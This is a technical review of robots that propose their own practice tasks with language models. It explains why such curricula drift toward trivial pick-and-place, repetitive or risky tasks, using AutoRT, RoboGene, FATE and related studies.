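# Trivial, repetitive and risky tasks in self-generated robot curricula

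## How a robot proposes its own practice tasks

Some robots choose what to practise. A model called the task proposer receives a camera image of the scene and suggests tasks for the robot to try. It is usually a large language model or a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and answers in text. An executor then attempts the tasks, often with one person watching several robots or with nobody in the room. The executor can be a script, a learned policy, robot code written by a model, or a human operator. The resulting sequence of tasks is called a self-generated curriculum. No person writes it in advance, and over a long run its tasks can become too easy, too similar, or dangerous.

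### Why robots collect their own data

The simplest way to teach a robot arm is imitation. A person controls the robot remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and motions, and a neural network learns to reproduce the motions. The weakness of this method, according to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), is that the network learns only from recorded situations, so a gripper that drifts slightly off an object may reach a state that no demonstration covers.

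Training data therefore needs to be varied as well as plentiful, and robotics lacks both variety and volume. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), it took 18 research institutions to gather DROID, a dataset of 76,000 recorded attempts at 86 tasks. Its 350 hours amount to about fifteen days of continuous motion. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) observes that captioned images and video cover far more scenes, tools and materials than robot recordings do, but they rarely contain the motor commands a robot would need.

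*Tether* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot practise alone because teleoperated data grows only in proportion to the hours people put in. Simulation takes less human effort, but the paper describes transferring skills from simulation to cluttered real scenes as an open problem, especially where contact between objects is complex.

Robots gathered their own data long before language models proposed tasks. According to Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues in *AutoRT* (2024), that work mostly took place in laboratories, on grasping, pushing or pick-and-place. Researchers set the task and the robot repeated it, which removed the need for an operator but added little variety. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mirchandani and colleagues in which extra autonomous data brought modest gains that levelled off and sometimes reversed. Every real attempt also takes robot time and supervision,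 wears the hardware and requires a scene reset, yet the robot learns very little from repeating a task it already does well. A task proposer is meant to add variety without a person having to think up each task.

### One cycle, with AutoRT as the example

AutoRT, from Google DeepMind, is an old system for this field, but Ahn and colleagues ran it for seven months and document nearly every stage of it. They used 53 robots in four office buildings, with more than 20 running at once at the peak. The robots recorded about 77,000 attempts, or episodes, under more than 6,650 different instructions. One person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones.

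Each cycle begins with the robot driving to an object it might handle. Software scores each mapped object from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the average of a fixed list of familiar items (apple, cup, drawer and so on). The robot then picks its destination at random, with probability proportional to the score, so it would choose an object scoring 0.8 twice as often as one scoring 0.4. The developers chose this weighting to favour easier tasks, so the bias toward them exists before the proposer suggests any task.

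When the robot arrives, a vision-language model describes the scene and names five objects in it. A separate language model receives this text, without the image, and returns a list of candidate tasks. Its prompt also contains a robot constitution, a list of rules the model must apply, covering, for example, sharp objects and the limits of a single arm. Ahn and colleagues did not fine-tune the language model for the job.

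The candidate tasks then go through a task filter, a rule or model that accepts or rejects each task before the robot moves. In AutoRT, the filter is another call to a language model, which either assigns each task to an executor or gives a reason for rejecting it. The executors are a human teleoperator, a script that can only pick things up, and RT-2, a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a learned policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motion.

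AutoRT randomly chooses an executor, such as teleoperation, before it asks a language model for tasks. The odds depend mainly on how many people are available. If one person is watching three robots, AutoRT chooses teleoperation less than a third of the time. The request for tasks includes wording to suit the chosen executor, so staffing levels influence what the language model proposes. The robot then attempts a random task from the accepted ones that match the executor.

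Most systems of this type need to check whether each attempt succeeded. In Tether, a vision-language model compares pictures from the left, right and wrist cameras taken before and after the attempt. AutoRT computes a novelty score after each episode, a number that is higher for tasks or outcomes unlike those already on record. It measures how far the episode's images lie from clusters of earlier data, not whether the attempt succeeded. Ahn and colleagues used diversity as their main measure of the collected data because methods for learning from such data were still weak.

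Next, the system updates its memory. AutoRT saved its episodes to a dataset for training other models but included nothing about them in its next request for tasks. Newer systems often keep a working memory in text or code. For example, in *RoboEvo²* (2026), a coding agent stores lessons from individual tasks and moves those that hold across tasks into a general memory.

The last stage is the reset. An AutoRT robot returned to its starting state by itself, and a supervisor occasionally rearranged the scene by hand. Liang and colleagues avoided most of this work by choosing tasks that undo one another. For example, placing a toy pineapple on the table sets up the task of placing it on the shelf. Their robot ran for 26 hours and needed help five times, for about a minute in total.

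Current systems follow this outline with different components. In *PlayWorld*, by Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), a vision-language model proposes tasks to a VLA for up to eight hours without supervision, including overnight. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, by Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), a team of language-model agents invents tasks in simulation, writes robot code to attempt them, and saves what works in a skill library.

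### Fixed, history-reading and trained proposers

How a curriculum goes wrong depends a good deal on whether past attempts can influence the proposer.

A fixed proposer, like those in AutoRT and PlayWorld, receives only the current scene and its standing instructions. Given the same scene, it is as likely to propose a particular task on the last day as on the first. The record of attempts still grows more lopsided, because the robot keeps adding attempts at the tasks proposed most often. Suppose a scene allows twenty tasks and five of them receive 80% of the proposals. After 200 attempts, the robot has tried each of those five about 32 times and each of the other fifteen fewer than three times. The odds change only when the scene does, and the robot alters the scene as it works. For example, if it pushes an object out of reach, there are fewer tasks to propose.

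A proposer with access to its own history can correct this. Zhang and colleagues give theirs access to the skill library and a memory of failures. Liang and colleagues use a simpler method. They fix the set of tasks in advance, count the successes on each, and favor tasks with fewer successes when choosing the next target. They choose using a softmax over the negated counts, so the probability of choosing task *i* with *n* successes is proportional to exp(−*n*), up to a scaling constant in the exponent. If that constant is one, for example, a task three successes behind another is about twenty times as likely to be chosen.

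The rule discourages repetition of easy tasks, but it would also assign nearly all the practice to any task the robot could never do, because that task's success count would stay at zero. Tether has some protection against this, since each task starts from ten human demonstrations and a vision-language model plans a feasible route to the target. Any proposer of this kind is also affected by errors in its records, because a false success can make it drop a task too early and a false failure can make it keep assigning a task the robot has already done.

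FIND (Luo et al., 2026) is a comparable system on real hardware, in which a vision-language model selects feasible tasks with low recent success rates. Success on eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%, but people still reset the scene when necessary.

A trained proposer changes according to the results of its earlier tasks. It may be a network that is rewarded for good tasks, or a language model whose instructions another program rewrites. *RoboACE* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses the second approach in simulation. It keeps all model weights frozen and alternates between revising the prompts, tools and memory of the part that chooses tasks and those of the part that carries them out.

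Such a proposer shifts toward the kinds of task its feedback favours. If the feedback favours tasks that the executor fails, an impossible task scores as well as an instructive one. RoboACE uses software to check that each new scene is physically valid and that the robot can reach what it needs to, and a judge model to check that the instruction, goal and scene agree. Neither check establishes that the whole task can be solved. Another component occasionally reviews the long-run record for lines of revision that have stalled or become repetitive.

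Success on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, rose from 59.0% to 74.0% between the initial and final versions. Both sides changed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the revised choice of tasks. The result comes from a single development run.

### Three drifts

Trivial drift is an increase in the share of practice spent on tasks the robot already completes so reliably that another attempt changes nothing. It can happen even if the list of tasks stays the same, because the robot gets better at them.

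Repetitive drift means that a robot's curriculum concentrates on a few objects or a few task families. A task family is a set of tasks that share an action, such as all "pick up X" tasks. Repetitive drift doesn't depend on difficulty, so a robot that fails three hundred times at the same stiff drawer has a curriculum that is both repetitive and hard.

Risky drift is a rise in the share of tasks, or of ways of carrying them out, that could injure someone or damage the robot or its surroundings. Drift toward trivial or repetitive tasks is a form of collapse, in which practice narrows to a few task families, objects or difficulty levels. Risky drift often broadens practice instead. Pushing a robot to try unfamiliar tasks can also lead it to hazardous ones, so a remedy for collapse may increase the risk.

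A curriculum can be poor even when every task in it is good, because the same tasks may be repeated too often. A filter like AutoRT's evaluates each task separately, so it is right to accept "Pick up the cup" both the first time and the four-hundredth. Detecting the repetition requires a count over the whole record. An average is not enough, since AutoRT's totals imply no more than about twelve episodes per instruction on average, but a few instructions could still have thousands each. A count can also overstate repetition, because the same instruction in two different buildings may yield quite different data.

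A single dangerous task can be enough to cause harm. If one accepted task in a thousand were dangerous (an illustrative rate), a run of AutoRT's length would include 77 dangerous attempts. Tasks that are harmless individually can also do damage when a robot performs many of them, for example by wearing out its gripper.

### Where each drift can enter

The table follows the cycle in order. It lists possible routes, some of which no one has yet measured in isolation.

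| Stage | Drift | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Scene description | Repetitive, risky | The same room yields the same few objects; the description omits a hazard |
| Proposal | All three | Common, simple tasks dominate the model's output; requests for originality favour odd interactions |
| Filtering | Trivial, risky | Strict rules remove hard tasks along with dangerous ones; loose rules let dangerous ones through |
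| Choice of executor | Trivial | A limited executor restricts the robot to simple tasks |
| Attempt | Risky | The motion departs from a harmless instruction |
| Success check | Trivial, risky | Simple outcomes are easier to verify; the check ignores damage |
| Memory update | All three | The record keeps only successes, stores near-copies as new skills, or credits a spill as novel |
| Reset | Repetitive, risky | Practice restarts from the same layout; objects end up near an edge with nobody present |

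The ways risk enters at the first and third stages are connected. AutoRT's filter receives the wording of the tasks, the rules and a summary of what each executor can do, but not the image or the scene description. A rule against touching electrical equipment will stop "pick up the laptop", but it won't stop "pick up the cup" when the cup is full and next to a laptop. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem that converting the scene into text creates a bottleneck, and that perception errors, such as invented objects, can spread from there to later stages.

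Success checks can also miss problems. Luo and colleagues note that a faster lift can come with excessive grip force or leave the object in a fragile position. A check that tests only whether the object left the table would count that lift as a success, and the memory would then record it as a method worth repeating.

Failure rates are ambiguous too. Luo and colleagues point out that similar probabilities of failure may reflect a missing skill, a target the robot cannot reach, or an unsafe movement. More practice is the right response only to a missing skill. A task proposer that uses only success rates cannot tell these cases apart, so it is as likely to schedule unreachable targets and unsafe movements as skills worth learning.

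## Why language models keep proposing pick-and-place

Many of the tasks that language models propose for robot arms amount to picking up an object and putting it somewhere else. This is partly because of how the models learn and partly because of how developers choose what information the model receives and which answers to accept. AutoRT is a good case for separating these causes because Ahn and colleagues published the prompts they wrote for all three executors.

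### Three prompts for three executors

AutoRT's script could only pick things up, so its prompt limited the language model to choosing an object and writing the task as the word "pick" and the object's name.

The prompt for RT-2 listed seven patterns: open, close, pick or knock down an object, place it upright, move it near another object, or carry it from one location to another. The prompt also included an instruction that the combinations should make sense, so the model could propose opening a drawer but not an apple.

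The teleoperation prompt was much freer, since a person controlling the robot can attempt almost anything its single arm allows. Ahn and colleagues ruled out "boring pick and place" and tasks that move objects near each other. They asked for creative and dexterous motions, such as inserting a key into a lock.

| Executor | Scene information in the prompt | Permitted tasks | Tasks requested | Episodes |
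|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Object list | "Pick" and an object | 3 | 73,293 |
| RT-2 | Room descriptions and object list | Seven patterns | 10 | 936 |
| Teleoperator | Room descriptions and object list | Anything within the rules except simple relocation | 10 | 3,060 |

A scripted picking policy carried out about 95% of AutoRT's episodes. The prompt for that policy allowed only picking tasks, so the large share of picking in the dataset comes from the executor and is almost no evidence of what the language model tends to propose.

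A list of permitted actions can favour relocation even when it includes other verbs. For example, with five small objects that don't open, RT-2's patterns allow five "pick" tasks, five "knock down" tasks, five "place upright" tasks and twenty "move near" tasks, because each object can go next to any of the other four. Pick and move tasks therefore make up 25 of the 35, or 71%, before adding any that carry an object from one location to another. Removing silly tasks, such as standing a napkin upright, raises the share further. A proposer that chose at random from the remaining tasks would look biased toward pick-and-place.

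### Five objects and a list of rules

The scene description similarly narrows the options. In one published example, AutoRT lists five objects: soap, a napkin, a snack, a cloth and a sponge. A list of names omits details such as a spill on the table or a crumpled cloth, which determine whether wiping or folding makes sense. Picking up makes sense for all five objects in any state. The room descriptions can supply some of the missing detail, but the script's prompt did not include them.

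The objects in the proposed tasks also depend on the building. Ahn and colleagues note that a robot in an office mostly encounters office supplies and so gets office tasks. They responded by scattering toys, drink cans and other items around the rooms and swapping them every day.

AutoRT's constitution then rules out many tasks other than moving objects. It excludes tasks that involve sharp objects, electrical devices, living things or anything heavier than a book, and tasks that need two arms, such as opening a bottle. If a desk holds scissors, a laptop and a bottle of water, the model is not allowed to propose cutting paper, typing or unscrewing the cap, but it can propose moving the bottle. The lack of variety in its proposals therefore partly reflects the limits of what the robot can safely do.

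### Verbs in robot datasets

In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) audited the instructions in several datasets that researchers use to train or test VLAs. RT-1, one of the largest, contains 577 distinct instructions built from only 49 words. Its six verbs are pick, move, knock, place, open and close, the same six that AutoRT's prompt allowed for RT-2. The only words shared by all the robot datasets in their vocabulary comparison were "move", "close", "open" and "pick".

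Particular objects are also paired with particular verbs in the instructions. In RT-1, people often told the robot to pick a banana but never to move one, and they used "knock" mostly for can-shaped objects. Wanna and colleagues point out that some of these limits are artificial, since a robot could also knock over an upright sponge.

They also found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in the VLA datasets were unique. This is weaker evidence that the datasets are narrow than it seems, because researchers deliberately record many attempts under the same instruction, and a robot may need them to learn the motion. The small vocabulary is stronger evidence. Even BridgeV2, which covers tabletop tasks with toys, kitchenware and cloths, has only 17 verbs with at least 30 training examples each, according to *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026). The robots' operators wrote those instructions.

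These datasets train the executor, but usually not the language model that proposes tasks. They affect the proposals indirectly. A policy learns a handful of actions from them, a developer lists those actions in the prompt, and the language model proposes them. The new attempts add more examples of the same actions.

Widening the list of verbs may not be enough to break this cycle. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six robot policies in simulation on data that paired each verb with only one object, for example grasping with a sphere and pulling with a car. They then gave instructions that broke the pairing, such as grasping the car. A policy could mistakenly grasp the sphere or pull the car. Five of the six policies made the second kind of mistake more often, repeating the motion they had learned for the named object. A proposer could therefore vary its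 verbs and still get the same motions from such a robot.

### AutoRT's proposals when pick-and-place was off limits

The teleoperation prompt is a better test of the language model because it gave the model room to propose other kinds of task and told it to do so. Ahn and colleagues print 20 sample tasks from this prompt, ten for each of two vision-language models that described the scenes. Seventeen of the 20 involve picking up, placing or otherwise moving an object. The other three are opening a drawer, opening a box of tissues and closing a box. None resembles inserting a key into a lock. The paper doesn't give the count of 17, which comes from its printed list.

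The sample is small and hand-picked, and the prompt printed in the paper may not be the exact version that produced it. One of the tasks, "Move orange near paper", is the kind of task the prompt prohibits. It also matches an example in the prompt for AutoRT's filter word for word, so it may have come from a prompt rather than from a scene containing an orange and some paper.

Ahn and colleagues found AutoRT's instructions more varied than those of earlier datasets. To measure variety, they represented the meaning of each instruction as a vector of length one and averaged the distances between vectors. AutoRT scored 1.137 with the better of the two scene describers, compared with 1.073 for RT-1's hand-designed tasks and an ideal of 1.414. But the score also depends on nouns and adjectives, not just verbs. "Pick up the banana" and "Pick up the stapler" count as different instructions, although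 the robot does much the same thing for both. A scene describer that supplies more colours and object names can therefore raise the score without adding any new actions.

In a separate experiment, Ahn and colleagues tested whether a stated purpose could steer the proposals. They put a robot in front of five scenes and gave the language model guidance such as "collect gardening tasks". They compared its tasks with those from the same system without guidance and from a template that paired random verbs with visible objects. They judged 75 tasks from each method for relevance (whether the task followed the guidance) and feasibility.

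| Proposer | Relevant | Feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Random verb and object | 27% | 52% |
| Language model, no guidance | 28% | 83% |
| Language model, with guidance | 61% | 77% |

The gain in relevance is large. The drop in feasibility is four tasks out of 75, which is too few to conclude that guidance makes tasks harder to carry out.

The printed examples suggest that guidance changed the actions too. All ten unguided examples only move objects, and one is to pick up a glass and put it back down. Six of the ten guided examples still do little more than move objects, but the rest include pouring water into a planter, removing dead leaves and coiling a cable. Giving the model a purpose seems to have produced more variety than telling it to avoid boring tasks, although no experiment compared the two directly. The guided list also includes unplugging a cable from some electronics, which seems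 to conflict with the rule against electrical objects.

### Typicality bias

A base language model learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text, so it gives common phrases high probabilities. Developers then usually train it on people's choices between answers, which makes it more likely to produce the kind of answer people chose.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that preference training narrows a model's output because annotators systematically favour familiar text. They call this tendency typicality bias and tested for it in existing preference datasets. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tended to favour answers that were more likely under a base model, even when the answers were matched for correctness.

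To see how this could affect robot tasks, suppose a base model proposes pick-and-place 40% of the time and six other task families 10% of the time each, and that all the tasks are equally good. Preference training commonly maximises a reward while penalising the model for moving away from its base version. The optimal model then gives answer *y* a probability proportional to *p*(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β), where *p*(*y*) is the base model's probability for *y*, *r*(*y*) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

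If familiarity adds α log *p*(*y*) to the reward, the new probability is proportional to *p*(*y*) raised to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, training squares each probability and rescales the results. Before rescaling, pick-and-place gets 0.16 and the other six families together get 0.06, so pick-and-place's share rises from 40% to about 73%. The annotators in this example don't prefer pick-and-place itself. They only like what is familiar, and training amplifies whatever was already common. Collecting more preferences of the same kind would not help, since even a perfect estimate of what annotators like would include their liking for the familiar.

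Some evidence suggests that preference training is the stage responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved diversity and direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, reduced it. For 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, the answers given to each question after alignment all had roughly the same meaning. However, TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, so agreement on a correct answer is not a defect there. Similar answers would be more concerning if the prompt asked for ten different things to do with a sponge.

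Preference training may not be the only cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. A batch of robot examples could have a similar effect on the tasks a model proposes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are too varied on some datasets, and that fine-tuning can move models toward the target whether they start too narrow or too varied, so narrowing is not inevitable.

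It is also unclear how far different models share the same favourites. The paper on character names cites a study in which panels of models gave similar answers to open-ended questions. But in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found marked differences between models when they asked them to invent 1,000 queries without examples. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. The highest scores were 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5, so even these models produced only about a dozen kinds of query in a thousand.

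Yu and colleagues tried several ways of supplying example instructions from a pool of 175, and each moved the new queries closer to the pool. The best method scored 29.1, compared with 20.0 for the pool itself. Examples can therefore shift a model away from its usual answers and toward whatever the examples have in common. If the examples in a robot prompt were mostly pick-and-place, they would strengthen the bias.

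Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a method that needs no retraining, which is to ask the model for answers together with their probabilities so that less typical ones also appear. In the later *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), however, the method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of those answers in 100 attempts with the plain request and 77.6% with the method's original wording. The gap was smaller for Llama 8B, at 92.4% and 89.3%. AutoRT's teleoperation prompt already requested ten tasks in one reply, which is similar to the plain request, but its printed samples are still mostly pick-and-place.

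AutoRT uses a language model both to propose tasks and to filter them, so typicality bias could enter at both steps. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that the later stages of training make a model's own writing more predictable but barely change which texts it prefers when judging other writing. Earlier studies it cites found that model judges favour text they can easily predict. A filter might therefore favour familiar tasks, but preference training would probably not be the main cause.

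These results all come from written answers, such as stories, factual replies and general queries. None of the tests measured whether preference training makes a model propose more pick-and-place. One could test this by giving a base model and its preference-trained version the same scenes and comparing the verbs in the tasks they propose.

### Counting skills in proposed robot tasks

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct measurement in *RoboGene*. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models, to write 900 tasks each for one-armed, two-armed and mobile robots. The prompts contained complete lists of eight settings, 1,137 objects and 118 skills, so neither model was limited to a few objects and skills.

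GPT-4o used 30 of the 118 skills and Gemini used 29. Nearly 90% of GPT-4o's tasks took place in a home, kitchen or office, which the authors attribute to its training text. The number of different objects levelled off at about 350 for GPT-4o and 250 for Gemini. A richer prompt is evidently not enough to make the tasks varied, and this is the best evidence that the models add their own bias. But part of the repetition may have a simpler cause, since neither model had a memory of the tasks it had already proposed.

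The human experts used an even narrower range of skills, about 18% compared with about 25% for each model, and simple actions like pick-and-place made up more than 40% of their tasks. They could consult everything written so far, but they soon resorted to swapping one object for another or changing its position. People wrote much of the text that language models learn from, so if people run out of ideas in the same way, the models' repetitive proposals are less surprising.

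The 40% figure is for the human tasks. Zhang, Wu and colleagues do not report the equivalent share for GPT-4o or Gemini, and it cannot be inferred from coverage, which counts a skill the same whether a model proposes it once or 300 times. They do describe the baselines' skills as heavily skewed, and they note that most earlier systems for generating tasks, a group that includes the simulation projects GenSim (2023) and RoboGen (2024), did not explicitly balance the overall mix of tasks.

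Counting verbs can make grasping tasks look rarer or more common than they are. The prompt in *GenDexHand* (2025), a system that generates simulated tasks for robot hands, requires simple tasks of one to three basic actions, written with "approach" and "grasp" instead of "pick up". A count of "pick up" would therefore find very little in the resulting tasks, although the hand still picks things up. Conversely, one of RoboGene's instructions is to grasp an eraser and wipe a whiteboard, which a count of first verbs would classify as grasping.

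RoboGene also produced varied tasks even though its prompt for two-armed robots includes a single pick-and-place example, which is to pick up two cups and place them 15 centimetres apart. The full system used 108 of the 118 skills, and no skill made up as much as 5% of the total. Other software repeatedly gave the model skills it had seldom used, and this seems to have outweighed the example.

### The case for pick-and-place

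Proposing pick-and-place is often sensible. The random template in AutoRT's experiment, which had no bias toward common pairings of verb and object, produced suggestions like "open keyboard", and barely half its tasks were feasible. The common sense that makes a language model avoid such tasks also makes it keep proposing ordinary ones.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues found the same trade-off when people tried the proposed tasks by teleoperation. A program that worked mechanically through the lists of settings, objects and skills covered 48% of the skills, but it generated tasks such as cooking a wrench, and operators succeeded in only 48% of their attempts. They succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-4o's tasks, 68% on Gemini's and 95% on the experts', which covered the fewest skills. Ahn and colleagues also blamed AutoRT's push for variety for the unsuitable tasks that got past their filter in one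 test.

Picking things up is also part of most longer jobs. Writing on a whiteboard starts with picking up the marker, and watering a plant starts with picking up the bottle. It makes sense for a robot that drops the bottle half the time to practise grasping before pouring, but not to keep practising grasping once it can do it reliably.

There is some evidence on how much a narrow set of training tasks hurts a robot's performance. Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained the same robot policy, π0, on four sets of 300 tasks, one each from the human experts, GPT-4o, Gemini and RoboGene. They first removed the tasks their robots could not carry out, then collected 15 demonstrations of each task they selected from the rest. They trained each version further on five new tasks, including hanging cups and lubricating gears, and tested it 1,500 times with unfamiliar objects, lighting, backgrounds and wording.

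The policy succeeded in 19.0% of trials after training on the experts' tasks, 15.8% with GPT-4o's, 17.8% with Gemini's and 40.2% with RoboGene's. The experts' tasks relied heavily on pick-and-place but did no worse than the language models' tasks, which covered a slightly wider range of skills. RoboGene's much broader set of workable tasks more than doubled the success rate. Its tasks also covered more objects and settings and were clearer and more logical, so the extra skills may account for only part of the gain.

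## How execution and success checks favour easy tasks

Even if a proposer suggests pouring, wiping and folding, the robot may spend nearly all its time picking things up. Tasks drop out at every stage of the cycle, usually for sensible reasons, and those that remain are often the easiest to carry out or check.

### Driving to familiar objects

AutoRT's deliberate bias toward easier tasks began with its choice of destination, which depended on an object's similarity to a list of about 70 familiar items. If *s* is that similarity, Ahn and colleagues calculate the object's score as

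score = (*s* − *s*min) / (*s*max − *s*min)

where *s*min and *s*max are the lowest and highest similarities on the robot's map. The robot chose a destination with probability proportional to score^β, and Ahn and colleagues set β to 1 to keep some variety. At β = 3, an object scoring 0.8 would be eight times as likely a destination as one scoring 0.4, instead of twice as likely. The formula also gives the least familiar object on the map a score of exactly zero, so the robot never selects it as a destination.

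Familiarity only roughly indicates how easy a task is. The list consists mostly of cans, cups, snacks and similar items, but it also includes "human" and "socket", although AutoRT's rules prohibited tasks involving people or electrical objects. Ahn and colleagues never changed the list or compared it with an alternative, so the size of its effect is unknown. The main text of their paper describes the weighting as favouring objects far from the familiar ones, but the formula and the stated aim both favour similarity.

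### AutoRT's 73,293 scripted picks

The table adds success rates to AutoRT's episode counts. The numbers of successes are estimates from multiplying each executor's episodes by its success rate.

| Executor | Episodes | Share of episodes | Success rate | Successes | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 73,293 | 94.8% | 21% | about 15,400 | 86% |
| Teleoperator | 3,060 | 4.0% | 82% | about 2,500 | 14% |
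| RT-2 | 936 | 1.2% | 4.7% | about 44 | 0.2% |

The script lowers the gripper to the named object, closes it, raises it 25 centimetres and stops without putting the object anywhere. If the robot cannot locate the object, the episode ends before the arm moves. In Ahn and colleagues' plots, the script's trajectories are far less varied than the human operators'.

RT-2 was the only executor that could practise tasks other than picking without a human operator. It rarely succeeded, because AutoRT's buildings and objects differed so much from RT-2's training data. Ahn and colleagues say that the low success rate influenced their decision to run it less often. In effect, the success rate affected the choice of tasks through the people who managed the robots. The proposer received no results or retraining, so the narrowing of AutoRT's tasks came from its mix of executors.

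The BridgeData V2 dataset has a very different mix of scripted and teleoperated recordings. According to figures in *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, 9,731 of its 60,096 recordings were scripted, about 16%. People teleoperated the rest, which is the labour AutoRT was meant to save.

The table also shows that a success filter doesn't always favour simple tasks. If Ahn and colleagues had kept only successful episodes, the script's share would have fallen from 95% to 86%, because the human operators succeeded much more often at tasks that were supposed to be harder. A success filter favours whatever the available executors do well, which for a robot working alone usually means the easy tasks.

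### What feasibility filters reject and repair

A feasibility filter can remove good tasks along with bad ones. Ahn and colleagues checked 259 tasks from 64 scenes by hand and judged 228 of them acceptable. AutoRT's filter rejected 45 tasks, 28 of which were acceptable. Ahn and colleagues consider it better to reject too many tasks than too few. They don't list the 28, so readers can't tell whether the filter was discarding harder tasks or making errors at random.

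*FATE* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to repair tasks instead of simply rejecting them. It works entirely in simulation, with an arm on a mobile base. A vision-language model checks whether each proposed task is feasible in the scene, for example whether the robot can reach the objects and whether the ingredient fits in the pot. The robot then attempts the task one step at a time, and the model diagnoses any failure and suggests a repair.

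| System | Valid scenes | Executable tasks | Feasible overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 41.5% | 30.4% | 12.6% |
| GenSim-V2, an earlier task generator | 58.2% | 51.2% | 29.8% |
| FATE, scene checks and repairs only | 93.8% | 69.7% | 65.4% |
| FATE, full system | 97.5% | 94.5% | 92.1% |

The overall figure is the product of the other two. Without any checks, roughly seven out of eight proposed tasks were unworkable.

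FATE detected 333 failures and repaired 298 of them. Some repairs change only how the robot performs the task, such as planning a new path or adjusting the grasp. Others change the task itself by replacing an object, resizing it or loosening the instruction. In a task that involved heating food in a microwave, the system replaced a raw egg with a ready meal and later resized an object that had collided during insertion. The instruction still made sense, but the robot no longer had to manage a tight fit. Some of the rise to 92.1% may therefore come from making hard tasks easier. Wei and colleagues group the repairs by stage, not by whether they made the task easier, so the size of this effect is unclear.

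Their definition of feasibility also has difficulty built into it. For a task τ, let Φ be the set of control policies that complete the task with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance. Feasibility is then the probability that a policy θ, drawn at random from the system's starting distribution ρ, belongs to that set:

μ(τ) = P(θ ∈ Φ), with θ drawn from ρ

A task counts as feasible if μ exceeds a minimum value. An impossible task has a μ of zero, but a delicate task that only a few unusual policies can perform may also fall below the threshold because its μ is close to zero. Wei and colleagues can't calculate μ directly, so they rely on scene checks and trial runs, which have a similar problem. Their model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.95 for detecting mismatches between objects and instructions but 0.83 for detecting failures during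 execution. The second score was lower partly because an impossible task can look much like one that the learning algorithm has failed to master.

The problem is worst for tasks that depend on contact and friction. When Wei and colleagues used only the scene checks and repairs, 20.6% of "open sliding window" tasks were feasible, compared with about 88% for the full system. A developer who kept only the tasks that were feasible at that stage would discard about four in five, even though the full system could make most of them feasible.

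FATE's tasks were nevertheless more varied than GenSim-V2's. The average similarity between task descriptions was 0.158 for FATE and 0.288 for GenSim-V2, and between scene images it was 0.189 and 0.717, respectively. Checking feasibility evidently doesn't force a generator into a narrow set of tasks. But the two systems differ in many ways, and Wei and colleagues don't compare the variety of FATE's tasks before and after repair, so the repairs may have reduced it. Comparing task descriptions also wouldn't detect a repair that only made the pot bigger.

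### Tasks that can be checked and reset

Developers often narrow the range of tasks themselves, because unattended practice needs an automatic way to judge each attempt and set up the next one. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) report that they considered having a robot improve at folding laundry by learning from its own successes, but found this impractical because clothes and starting positions varied too much. They switched to folding a sock, and after 250 demonstrations the robot succeeded about 30% of the time.

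Then they struggled to detect success. They trained a classifier on 200 demonstrations and 700 hand-labelled attempts, but it was still wrong 10 to 20% of the time. A shorter, stiffer sock and a table with more friction didn't solve the problem. The robot often folded the sock twice into a Z shape, for example, which was hard to tell from a proper fold without depth information.

Their next task was hanging an oven mitt on a hook, and simple colour thresholds were enough to recognise success. But over several hundred attempts in a day, the success rate of an unchanged policy dropped, probably because repeated handling had deformed the mitt. The rate recovered after the mitt had rested for several hours. The mitt also got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach about once every 100 attempts, until they tied a string to it so that the robot could pull it back. They point out that if even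 1% of resets fail, someone has to keep watching.

Mirchandani and colleagues conclude that this kind of autonomous practice is realistic only for rigid-body tasks with easy and safe resets, such as pick-and-place, insertion, or opening things with hinges and slides. No language model was involved in narrowing the tasks to these. A proposer added afterwards would have had few tasks to choose from, however inventive its proposals were.

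The study is two years old, but a 2026 survey, also called *Physical AI*, still treats reliable success checks and resets as conditions for collecting data autonomously at scale. It contrasts washing a cup, which has no simple check or reset, with grasping in QT-Opt, an early Google project in which seven robot arms attempted more than 580,000 grasps. The Shanghai laboratory's *Physical AI* warns developers against favouring short tasks just because their success is easy to detect.

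The need to reset scenes favours reversible tasks more than easy ones. According to *RoboCat* (2023), an older system for robot arms, resetting a scene can be almost as complicated as doing the task. RoboCat used a pool of policies so that one could restore the starting conditions for another, much as Tether's tasks undo one another. That works for stacking and unstacking blocks but not for cutting paper. A difficult task can also have a very easy reset. Mirchandani and colleagues' robot only had to fling a sock to unfold it.

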